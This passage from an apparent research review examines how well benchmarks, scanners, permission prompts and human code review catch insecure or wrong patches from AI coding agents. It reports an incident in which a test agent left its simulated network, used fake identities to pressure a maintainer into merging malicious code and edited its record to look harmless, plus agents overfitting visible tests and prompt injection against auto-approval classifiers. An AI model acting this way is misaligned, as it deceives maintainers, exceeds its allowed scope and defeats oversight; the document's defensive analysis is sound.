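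The table shows what share of the 213 bugs passed each stage, for seven of the 11 agents and on average. Atlantis and RoboDuck are specialised repair systems from a US government competition. Atlantis also had a larger budget than the others.

| Agent | Original crash stopped | All related crashes stopped | Behaviour preserved as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
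| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The top three agents' success rates fall from over 97 percent for stopping the original crash to between 75 and 82 percent when related inputs are also tested, and to a little over half when the program must also behave correctly. Codex stopped the original crash for 207 bugs, but for 33 of these, a related input still crashed the program. For another 48, the patch stopped every known crash but the program no longer behaved as it should, which left 126 accepted fixes.

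The 48 appear to be a security problem, not just a quality problem. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and judged that none had fixed the vulnerability. Most had changed code further along and left the cause in place. Without that comparison, the agents' scores would have been about 8 points higher on average.

Ranking agents by the first stage alone is also misleading. GPT-5 in OpenHands stops almost as many of the original crashes as the leading agents, but it ranks eighth when all the checks are applied, behind a Gemini model that stops far fewer crashes.

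Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 had added a narrow guard near the crash, such as a size check. In rdkit, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but the same bad values then reached other arrays. Other failed patches changed what the program does. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for 3D models, which changed the number of faces in the loaded model. The agent Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

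Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per bug increased Codex's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, and there were 67 bugs that no agent could fix. However, all the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might improve the results.

PatchBench's scores are probably lower than agents would get on typical memory bugs, because it includes only bugs with a misleading crash report. Fewer than a third of the bugs in SEC-bench had one. But the checks also accept some bad patches. A manual review found that about 7 percent of the accepted Codex patches only partly fixed the cause, and excluding them would lower Codex's score to about 55 percent.

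### Silent failures

Memory errors in C usually announce themselves with a crash. Many flaws in web applications do not, and Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, call a patch a silent failure if it passes the functional checks but is insecure. The researchers, at Tampere University in Finland, gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable results. A scanner and a scoring rule flagged 252 of the patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. They fall into three groups:

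- Omission (82 cases): the agent leaves out a necessary protection. Often it kept a dangerous function call from the original code and tidied up around it. One patch renamed variables and limited the length of the input, but still passed the user's text to the operating system as a command.
- Introduction (52 cases): the agent adds a flaw that was not there before. In 10 cases it wrote a password, key or other secret directly into the code.
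- Inadequacy (36 cases): the agent adds a defence that an attacker can get around. To keep users inside one folder, for example, an agent compared file paths as plain text, which does not account for how paths work.

Inadequacy had the highest average risk score, and Bai and colleagues suggest that a half-working defence may be worse than none. But the score only counts warning signs in the code, such as user input near a dangerous call, and nobody tried to exploit the patches. More convincingly, they also argue that a visible defence may lead the next reader of the code to think the problem is fixed.

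Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, often with one as reviewer. In the confirmed cases, the reviewing agent rarely flagged the flaw. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often such reviewers fail, because the collection excludes flaws that a reviewer caught and had repaired. The study gives better evidence of why reviewers miss flaws. In one task, the planning agent split the job into reading a file and formatting the reply, but did not require that users stay inside a safe folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked whether the work was complete.

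The frameworks also made the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of flaw, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The frameworks all used the same model, which may be the reason, although they were also given the same tasks and prompts.

The 16.5 percent figure (170 of 1,030) does not measure how often agent patches are silently insecure. After the first round, the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures. More than half of the tasks asked for new code rather than a repair. The 1,030 results also include patches that failed the functional checks, which a project would normally reject. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model.

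### Fixes for ordinary bugs

Most bugs that agents work on are unrelated to security. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new security flaws in patches for the everyday issues in SWE-bench, the large collection that SWE-bench Verified and Lite are drawn from. They counted a flaw only if at least two of three scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) flagged the file and a researcher then confirmed the flaw by hand.

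Llama 3.3, working without an agent framework, introduced 135 confirmed flaws across about 21,000 issues, while developers introduced 12 in their patches for the same issues. Llama's total is about 11 times the developers', but both rates are low, at about 0.6 and 0.06 percent. One Llama patch, written in response to a request for stronger password protection, used SHA-256 instead of the project's existing Argon2 method. Argon2 is deliberately slow to make passwords harder to guess, and SHA-256 is much faster. The patch also added a check based on MD5, which is even weaker.

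The researchers also examined published patches by four agents on the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set. Developers had introduced 2 flaws when fixing these issues. SWE-agent introduced 4, AutoCodeRover 3, HoneyComb 2 and OpenHands 44. Three issues accounted for 35 of OpenHands' flaws, and its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long. Because so few issues were affected, the results are weak evidence of which agent is safer.

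These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, except HoneyComb, whose model was not named. GPT-5.4 nano, a newer small model run without an agent framework, introduced 3 flaws on the same test set, about as many as the developers did.

The method probably misses many flaws. A missing permission check, like the one in the booking calendar, would rarely trigger one scanner, let alone two. The count also excludes flaws in temporary scripts and other leftover files, which made up 122 of the 195 initial candidates for OpenHands. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the repair itself, but those files were in the patch, and a careless maintainer could merge them.

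### Returning to the scene of a human mistake

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents make the same mistakes as people when writing new code, rather than when repairing it. They traced 105 C and C++ vulnerabilities to the changes that introduced them, restored the code to its state just before each change, and gave the agent the requirement the human developer had been working on.

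The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 23.8 percent of cases. In another 53.3 percent, the code did not work properly, so a project's tests would probably have stopped it. In the remaining 22.9 percent, the code worked but contained the original vulnerability or triggered a new scanner warning.

The researchers selected only tasks that the human developers had failed. An agent that avoids the mistake in about half of its working solutions therefore does better than those developers did on these tasks, but the benchmark cannot show how agents compare with people on ordinary work.

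### Why the rates differ

| Study | Task | Models | How the researchers found flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Repair known memory bugs with misleading crash reports | Mostly 2026 models | Generated inputs, comparison of outputs, project tests | Best agent fixes 59.2% of bugs |
| Bai and colleagues | Write or repair security-sensitive Python code | GPT-4o-mini | One scanner, a risk score, manual review | 170 silent failures in 1,030 results |
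| Sajadi and colleagues | Fix everyday Python bugs | Llama 3.3, GPT-5.4 nano, agents mostly on older Claude models | Agreement of two scanners, manual review | New flaws in 2 to 11 of 2,294 patches per agent |
| Chen and colleagues, SecureVibeBench | Add features where a person once introduced a flaw | 2025 models | Known attack, one scanner | Best agent correct and secure in 23.8% of tasks |

These results can all be true because the tasks differ. An everyday bug fix often touches nothing sensitive, so few patches can introduce a flaw. Every SecureVibeBench task contains at least one known opportunity to introduce one. In PatchBench, the flaw is already there, and the agent fails if it doesn't fix it.

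The results also depend on the choice of scanner. SecureVibeBench treats a single new Semgrep warning as suspicious. Its researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand and found that about half were harmless and only 11 percent were definitely vulnerable. Sajadi and colleagues discard every file that only one tool flags, which removes many false alarms but also any real flaw that only one tool detects.

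The measured rate of insecure fixes depends on whether it is calculated over all tasks or only over working solutions. On SecureVibeBench, SWE-agent produced working but insecure or suspicious solutions for 23 percent of all tasks, which amounts to 49 percent of its working solutions. The second figure is more useful to a maintainer, who mostly sees patches that have passed the tests. Sajadi and colleagues do not provide that figure because they count all patches, although the four agents in their study resolved only 22 to 34 percent of the issues.

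### Tests that reject correct fixes

All of these scores depend on the benchmark's own tests, which contain errors too. In 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models solved them inconsistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues report that some tests accepted only one particular implementation, while others checked for requirements that the issue never mentioned. The share for the whole benchmark is surely lower because OpenAI chose troublesome tasks, but the audited tasks with faulty tests alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

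Adding stricter tests can make this worse. SWE-ABS, which strengthens the same benchmark, found that its new tests were tied to details of the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks. After those tests were corrected, the stricter tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Some of the rejected patches are surely wrong, but the count doesn't show how many. PatchDiff, another audit, inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' version. It judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and the other 51 could not be classified.

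The same objection applies to PatchBench's comparison of outputs, since a valid fix may produce different output. The inspection of the 18 Codex patches is evidence against that objection, but the researchers did not report a similar inspection for the other agents.

Le and colleagues compared the crash test with a stricter standard. They collected 112 past bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust and ran each agent-written patch against the tests the developers had added with their own fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 percent of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7 percent. The figures for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0 were 77.7 and 43.8 percent.

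A patch can close the hole and still fail the developers' tests. One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which creates a list of values and crashed when it received a number and an empty list. The developers corrected the way the function recognises types. A more defensive patch could raise an error for any mix of types. That would stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the function would also reject a number combined with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP allows. The 30-point gap for Opus 4.7 is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that stopped the crash but left a hole that the developers' tests can detect.

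Small setup details can also shift the scores. When Le and colleagues told the same agent how to build and test each project, it stopped the crash in 92 percent of C and C++ cases instead of 72 percent. The agent also fixed a bug in the Go framework Fiber correctly and improved an existing test. The developers had edited the same test, so the benchmark could not insert their version and recorded the correct fix as a failure. In one full run, such conflicts affected up to about 32 percent of cases. Restoring the test files before scoring solves the problem.

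### Passing without solving the problem

Some agents pass by finding an existing fix. Le and colleagues describe three cases, all with Claude Code. In the first, the agent searched the web and downloaded the official fix. In the second, the bug report mentioned an earlier version of the same bug, and the agent found the old fix in the project's history and copied its approach. In the third, the researchers had told the agent to look for build instructions in a folder that also contained the developers' patch, and the agent's changes were identical to that patch.

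A sensible developer would look up an old fix, so it is hard to call this cheating. However, a high score may measure access to the official fix, which does not exist yet for a new vulnerability.

None of these studies measures how often agents delete or weaken tests, which OWASP warns about. The closest measurement comes from an experiment on 449 tasks that Wu and colleagues describe. The researchers gave a repair system one set of automatically generated tests and withheld the benchmark's own tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After the system revised its patches using the visible test results, 251 passed the visible tests, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The revisions increased the number of patches passing the visible tests by 22, but the number passing both sets by only 8. With GPT-4o, the increases were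 22 and 9.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The loop keeps whatever makes the visible tests pass, and a patch that works only for those tests is often easier to find than a correct one. The narrow guards in PatchBench arise in a similar way, since the agent had the crashing input and could keep revising its patch until the crash stopped. Both models in the 449-task experiment are old, and newer ones may overfit less. But in PatchBench, the best agents of 2026 still stop the crash far more often than they fix the bug.

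### Which checks catch which errors

| Error | Check that can catch it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fix blocks only the reported input | Fuzzing around that input | A failure that a machine can recognise, such as a crash |
| The fix stops the crash but gives wrong results | Comparison of outputs | A correct version or a specification |
| A dangerous function call remains | Static analysis | A rule for that call |
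| The agent writes a password or key into the code | Secret scanning | A recognisable format |
| The new defence has a way around it | Tests with known attacks on that kind of defence | Someone to choose the attacks |
| The agent deletes a feature | The project's tests | A test for that feature |
| The agent weakens a test | Running the original tests from the main branch | A person to approve legitimate changes to tests |
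| A permission check is missing | A test of who may do what | Someone who knows the rule |

Fuzzing seems to be the most neglected of these. Shen and colleagues ran their fuzzers for only 20 minutes per bug, and related inputs exposed faults in 33 of the Codex patches that had passed the first stage. GitHub's default checks for Copilot cloud agent do not include fuzzing. But it works best for memory errors, and for most web applications someone would need to define what counts as a failure.

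Comparing outputs is harder outside a benchmark, because the project has no correct version to compare against. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs, which would reveal a deleted feature or a changed 3D model. But a correct fix sometimes changes the output too, as in mruby, where the old version could silently give wrong answers. A person then has to decide which differences are intended.

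Static analysis works best on omissions, because a scanner can find the dangerous call in the code. Bai and colleagues used such a scanner to find many of their cases, so a project that runs one would already catch some of these "silent" failures. The scan should cover every file in the patch, because the multi-agent frameworks often introduced flaws in unrequested configuration files. It also makes sense to review a patch more closely if it changes an unusually large number of files. Llama's insecure patches changed 1.7 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches, but the difference is too small to use as a filter.

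Like the scanners, fuzzing and output comparison would miss the deleted membership check in the booking calendar, because the program would not crash and its output for current members would be correct. Someone who remembers the old links would still have to write a test to catch the deletion.

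## Studies of human review

A reviewer who remembers the old links in the booking calendar could catch the deleted membership check without any test. People make three separate decisions about a coding agent's work, and each gives them a different view of it:

| Decision | What the person sees | Problems that could be visible | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent start | The issue and the account that posted it | A strange request, an unknown author | The code the agent will write, error messages that appear later |
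| Approving an action during the work | One command, file access or plan | An unexpected download, a request for secrets | What a script does once it runs, flaws in the patch |
| Reviewing the finished change | The changed lines, the test results, the agent's explanation | Wrong or insecure fixes, edits to tests and instruction files | Untracked files, poisoned caches, secrets that have already left |

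Hostile text that looks like ordinary work is visible at the first decision but hard to recognize as hostile, and its effect on the code becomes visible only at the third. Wrong and insecure fixes also appear only in the finished change. Harm from the build and test loop may be visible only when the agent asks to run something, which it may not do. Manipulation through trusted people is hard to see at any point, because a familiar name helps reassure a reviewer.

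Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

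### Experiments with planted flaws

The best measurements of code review come from two online experiments that predate coding agents. In both, researchers at the University of Zurich hid security flaws in a Java code change and asked developers to review it. They did not reveal either study's real aim when recruiting participants.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a code change. The change was about 140 lines long and came from a program that manages employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions. One contained a textbook SQL injection vulnerability. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which gave the user an undeserved benefit. After the first review, the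 researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 participants to review a code change that contained two flaws. The program logged sensitive data when an error occurred and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some participants received no special instruction, while others were told at the start that the researchers were interested in security problems.

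| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when told about security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the 28 who had missed it |
| Unchecked negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the 52 who had missed it |
| Sensitive data in a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%), separate group |
| Passwords protected with MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%), separate group |

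(The 2021 paper's text gives 18 percent for the negative number, but its own counts work out to 21.)

Reviewers did well on SQL injection, which many developers recognize, and poorly on the other three flaws. Of the four, the unchecked number is most like the flaw in the booking calendar, because neither involves suspicious-looking code. To find either one, a reviewer has to ask what a user could do that the owners would not want. Even after a warning that something was wrong, 45 of the 66 reviewers never found the unchecked number.

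Reminding reviewers about security made a large difference in the 2022 experiment. The paper's claim that the reminder made them eight times more likely to find a flaw refers to odds, not probability. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. The share who found the logging flaw rose about fifteenfold, but only one person had found it without the reminder, and that person worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about exactly this mistake. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the two flaws.

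The reviewers' explanations suggest why a reminder helps. Many had focused on structure and readability, and one had assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Others did not know that MD5 was weak, and a reminder cannot supply that knowledge.

These rates could be too low for a real project, because the participants had nothing at stake and did not know the program, whereas a maintainer may know why a check exists. They could also be too high. The participants had only one change to review and nobody was waiting for it, and the 2022 study excluded the 357 visitors who gave up before the end. Nobody tried to mislead the participants, whereas a hostile issue comes with a plausible reason for the change. The 2022 study's instruction to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests carries over well to agents' pull requests.

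### Experiments with AI-written code

*From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of developers' security awareness, is the closest recent counterpart but much smaller, with 14 observed coding sessions using AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed at once that a function for updating profiles took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile, a missing permission check much like the calendar's. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it listed some. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. These results are not directly comparable with the Zurich detection rates because the participants were producing code with the assistant, not reviewing a colleague's pull request.

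A larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled "human" or "AI". The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept a wrong revision.

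Developers expect to be stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 percent said they demanded more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one. The survey covered whole pull requests and the experiment only single revisions, so both results may be right. But if developers don't act as they say they would, the experiment is better evidence of what gets merged.

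### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people who face many permission requests stop examining them. The usual evidence is the share of prompts that users accept. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent.

These high approval rates are weak evidence that users are inattentive, because most commands that an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user with perfect judgement would approve 99.9 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything automatically. However, plans are easier to disagree with than commands, and many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than its safety.

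Users often avoid approval prompts, which suggests that they find them tiresome. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that the approval step contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed every action in advance. Approval screens can also mislead users who do read them, because many show a command but not its effects.

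*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore permanently allow actions that a tired user approved carelessly.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

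Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model decides whether each action may proceed. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The counts imply that it missed 116 commands, of which the testers had blocked only 6. Adding human review after auto mode would therefore have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

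Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the results supported a product decision the company was about to announce. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The low stakes probably don't explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 percent, but they could explain much of it. The decline over the session is more convincing, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

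### The case for automatic approval

The main argument for automatic approval is that fatigue affects human reviewers but not classifiers. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's detection rate did not change with session length. Automatic approval also lets people focus on fewer decisions.

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the results of earlier commands or the agent's own explanations. A hostile error message can therefore mislead the agent but cannot reach the classifier directly. Another component scans command results for injected instructions before they reach the agent. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval.

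Anthropic's figures from real work are worse than those from the experiment. Anthropic collected 52 actions by its own staff's agents that went beyond what the person had authorised. The classifier let through 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of these cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The sample of harmful actions is small, but the cases really occurred, whereas the testers in the experiment saw commands chosen for being clearly dangerous.

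An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also ran 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result provides little evidence about how well the classifier works, because it had almost no successful attacks to stop. Even without permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent.

Auto mode also leaves most of the code the agent writes unexamined. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control. Deleting the calendar's membership check would be such an edit. This design therefore relies on a person at the third decision, even though automatic approval can replace one at the second.

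Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that a user who examines every command may be worse off with it. That seems right. The case for automatic approval is strong for routine commands in an environment where mistakes are easy to undo. It is much weaker for commands that publish a release or change a production database, and these are rare enough for a person to read each one.

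### Agent pull requests in public repositories

Studies of public repositories disagree about how often anyone reviews AI-assisted work:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper covering between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that about 80 percent of those without traceable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.
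- *On Autopilot?*, another 2026 study of open-source projects, found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

The two studies drew on different projects and counted reviews differently, so neither rate can be applied to a particular repository. For example, a maintainer who merges their own work in a hobby project has nobody to ask for a review. In the first study, the gap in review between AI and other pull requests disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that the gap comes from a small number of prolific contributors whose work gets less review.

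A fast merge is an unreliable sign of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 comparison of five agents, found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The paper suggests that people may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks, which would be quicker to review.

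Merged code may also contain security problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, also from 2026, reports the results of running the scanner Semgrep on 675 pull requests. Among those by Cursor, Semgrep flagged 11.1 percent of the accepted ones and 20.0 percent of the rejected ones. Reviewers may be catching some problems and missing others, but many scanner warnings are false alarms, and a project may reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to security.

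### A company that doubled its pull requests

Public repositories rarely show how much time reviewers have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a medium-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

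The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. AI caused only part of the increase, and the researchers cautiously estimate its effect at a factor of about 1.5, but reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

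| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have no comments, but the additional changes approved this way are unlikely to have all been flawless.

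A hypothetical team that has 20 hours a week for reviews and receives 40 changes can spend 30 minutes on each. At 2.09 times the volume, it receives about 84 changes and can spend about 14 minutes on each. If the changes also grow from 35 to 61 lines, as the median did at He and colleagues' company, the time per line falls from about 51 seconds to about 14. To keep spending 30 minutes on each change it reviews, the team would have to leave 44 of the 84 unreviewed.

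At the company in the study, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on fewer of them. Towards the end, the company also began letting an AI tool approve some pull requests automatically.

### Why flat reverts do not show that review worked

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so reverts might have increased if less human review had let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that the company merged changed little, falling from 91 to 85 percent.

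The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because the reviewers decide what to merge. A team that approved all changes without reviewing them would have a high merge rate.

Reverts happen after the merge, so they are more informative, but someone has to notice a problem first. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 changes, of which 20 break something obvious after release and 10 others contain a hidden security flaw. Reviewers at the first company catch 8 of the hidden flaws, and reviewers at the second catch none. If nobody discovers the remaining flaws that year, each company reverts only the 20 obvious failures, and their revert rates are almost identical. The calendar patch would contain one of the hidden flaws, since current members can export their list and nobody has a reason to complain.

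Developers may also repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. At the company in the study, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. The additional fixes may have addressed old bugs that developers now had time for, or new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records of the underlying bug reports. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, which is some evidence against the explanation that AI-written code introduced new bugs.

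If the share of merged changes that are bad stays constant, doubling the number of merges doubles the number of bad changes. For example, if one merged change in 200 has a hidden flaw, a team that goes from 1,000 to 2,090 merges adds about 10 flaws instead of 5, and a dashboard that reports only percentages would not show the increase.

He et al. interpret the flat figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that the figures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The figures are reassuring about failures that users notice within days, but they do not show that review was catching security flaws before the change or that automated review catches them now.

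### The maintainer who rejected malicious code

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped an attack by an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing how well models solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project.

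The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

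This is good evidence that a person can reject a malicious change despite organised pressure to accept it. Jia Tan's helpers had successfully used similar pressure on the maintainer of xz. The evidence is also less affected by selective reporting than most success stories, because AISI reviewed the records of all 122 test runs and would probably have noticed if another project had accepted such code.

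This is a single case, so it cannot give a detection rate. The pull request came from unfamiliar accounts, which gave the maintainer more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer has when a colleague assigned the work and the company's own agent wrote it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

A human reviewer can know things that no filter has access to, such as which former members still have a link, and can ask the reporter why a check should be removed. *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, a 2022 study, reports that OWASP regards secure code review as probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early. The Zurich results are consistent with this, because OWASP means a review that looks for security problems, and most everyday reviews do not.

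### Ways to improve review

The best-supported improvement is to ask reviewers to look for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, 61 percent of reviewers given this instruction found the MD5 flaw, compared with 21 percent of the others. If reviewers' misses were independent, a project would need four reviewers without the instruction to match one with it. The request takes almost no effort, but the experiment measured its effect on only a single review. Reviewers may soon stop reading a sentence that appears on every pull request, as they do with other repeated warnings. Projects could save the request for changes that affect logins, permissions or personal data, and make it specific. For the calendar patch, a good question would be "Who can do something after this change that they could not do before?"

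Smaller changes should also help, since complexity made developers more likely to accept wrong revisions in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey named limited size as a reason to trust an AI-written pull request. Teams can easily enforce a size limit by instructing agents to split up their work. However, this creates more pull requests, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss how the parts interact. A size limit also doesn't stop harmful changes that are already small, such as the calendar patch, which deletes a few lines.

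Risk-based routing sends sensitive changes to people and lets automatic checks handle more of the rest. In the hypothetical team with 84 changes, suppose 12 touch permissions, workflows or instruction files. Spending 45 minutes on each of these takes 9 of the 20 hours, which leaves about 9 minutes for each of the other 72. The team can then give the riskiest changes more time than it did before the increase, without hiring anyone.

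An attacker can then try to evade the routing rule by placing the harmful lines in a file that nobody marked as sensitive, and an export function may well be in such a file. Routing by file path is simple and predictable but misses these cases. A model that judges the content of each change could catch some of them, but the same text may mislead it too. A team could at least estimate how often its rule is wrong by fully reviewing a random sample of the supposedly harmless changes.

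The same idea applies to permission prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?*, a 2026 paper on agent approvals, used a simulation to compare rules for when to ask the user. It concluded that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. The simulation relied on an assumption about how quickly people tire, so it is better evidence for this principle than for any particular number of prompts.

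Independent reviewers are useful if they fail in different ways. Practitioners quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, a 2025 study, worried that if AI both wrote and reviewed code, the review might miss errors made in the writing. This concern is reasonable, since a hostile instruction file misled automated reviewers in the GitInject tests, and reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaws in the silent failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed. A model from another company that reads the owners' version of the instruction file would be more independent. A human reviewer is most independent if they read the changed lines before the agent's explanation, which may repeat the attacker's argument. A second person is worth adding for the most sensitive files, but if both people assume that someone else has checked the security, the second adds little.

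Better displays can reveal problems that reviewers otherwise cannot see. A diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, can mark invisible characters and list at the top any changes to instruction files, agent settings and workflows. In the durabletask case, such a list would have shown anyone who looked that the commit did not match its message, but it would not have stopped the commit by itself because the attacker did not need a reviewer's approval. A diff also leaves out untracked files, such as the AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test.

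None of the experiments planted hidden characters or agent settings, so they did not measure the benefit of these displays. But the displays take little effort to add and cause few false alarms in projects that seldom change such files. They don't help with the calendar patch, because every line of it is already visible. The most useful step there is to ask someone who knows the program why the second check was there.
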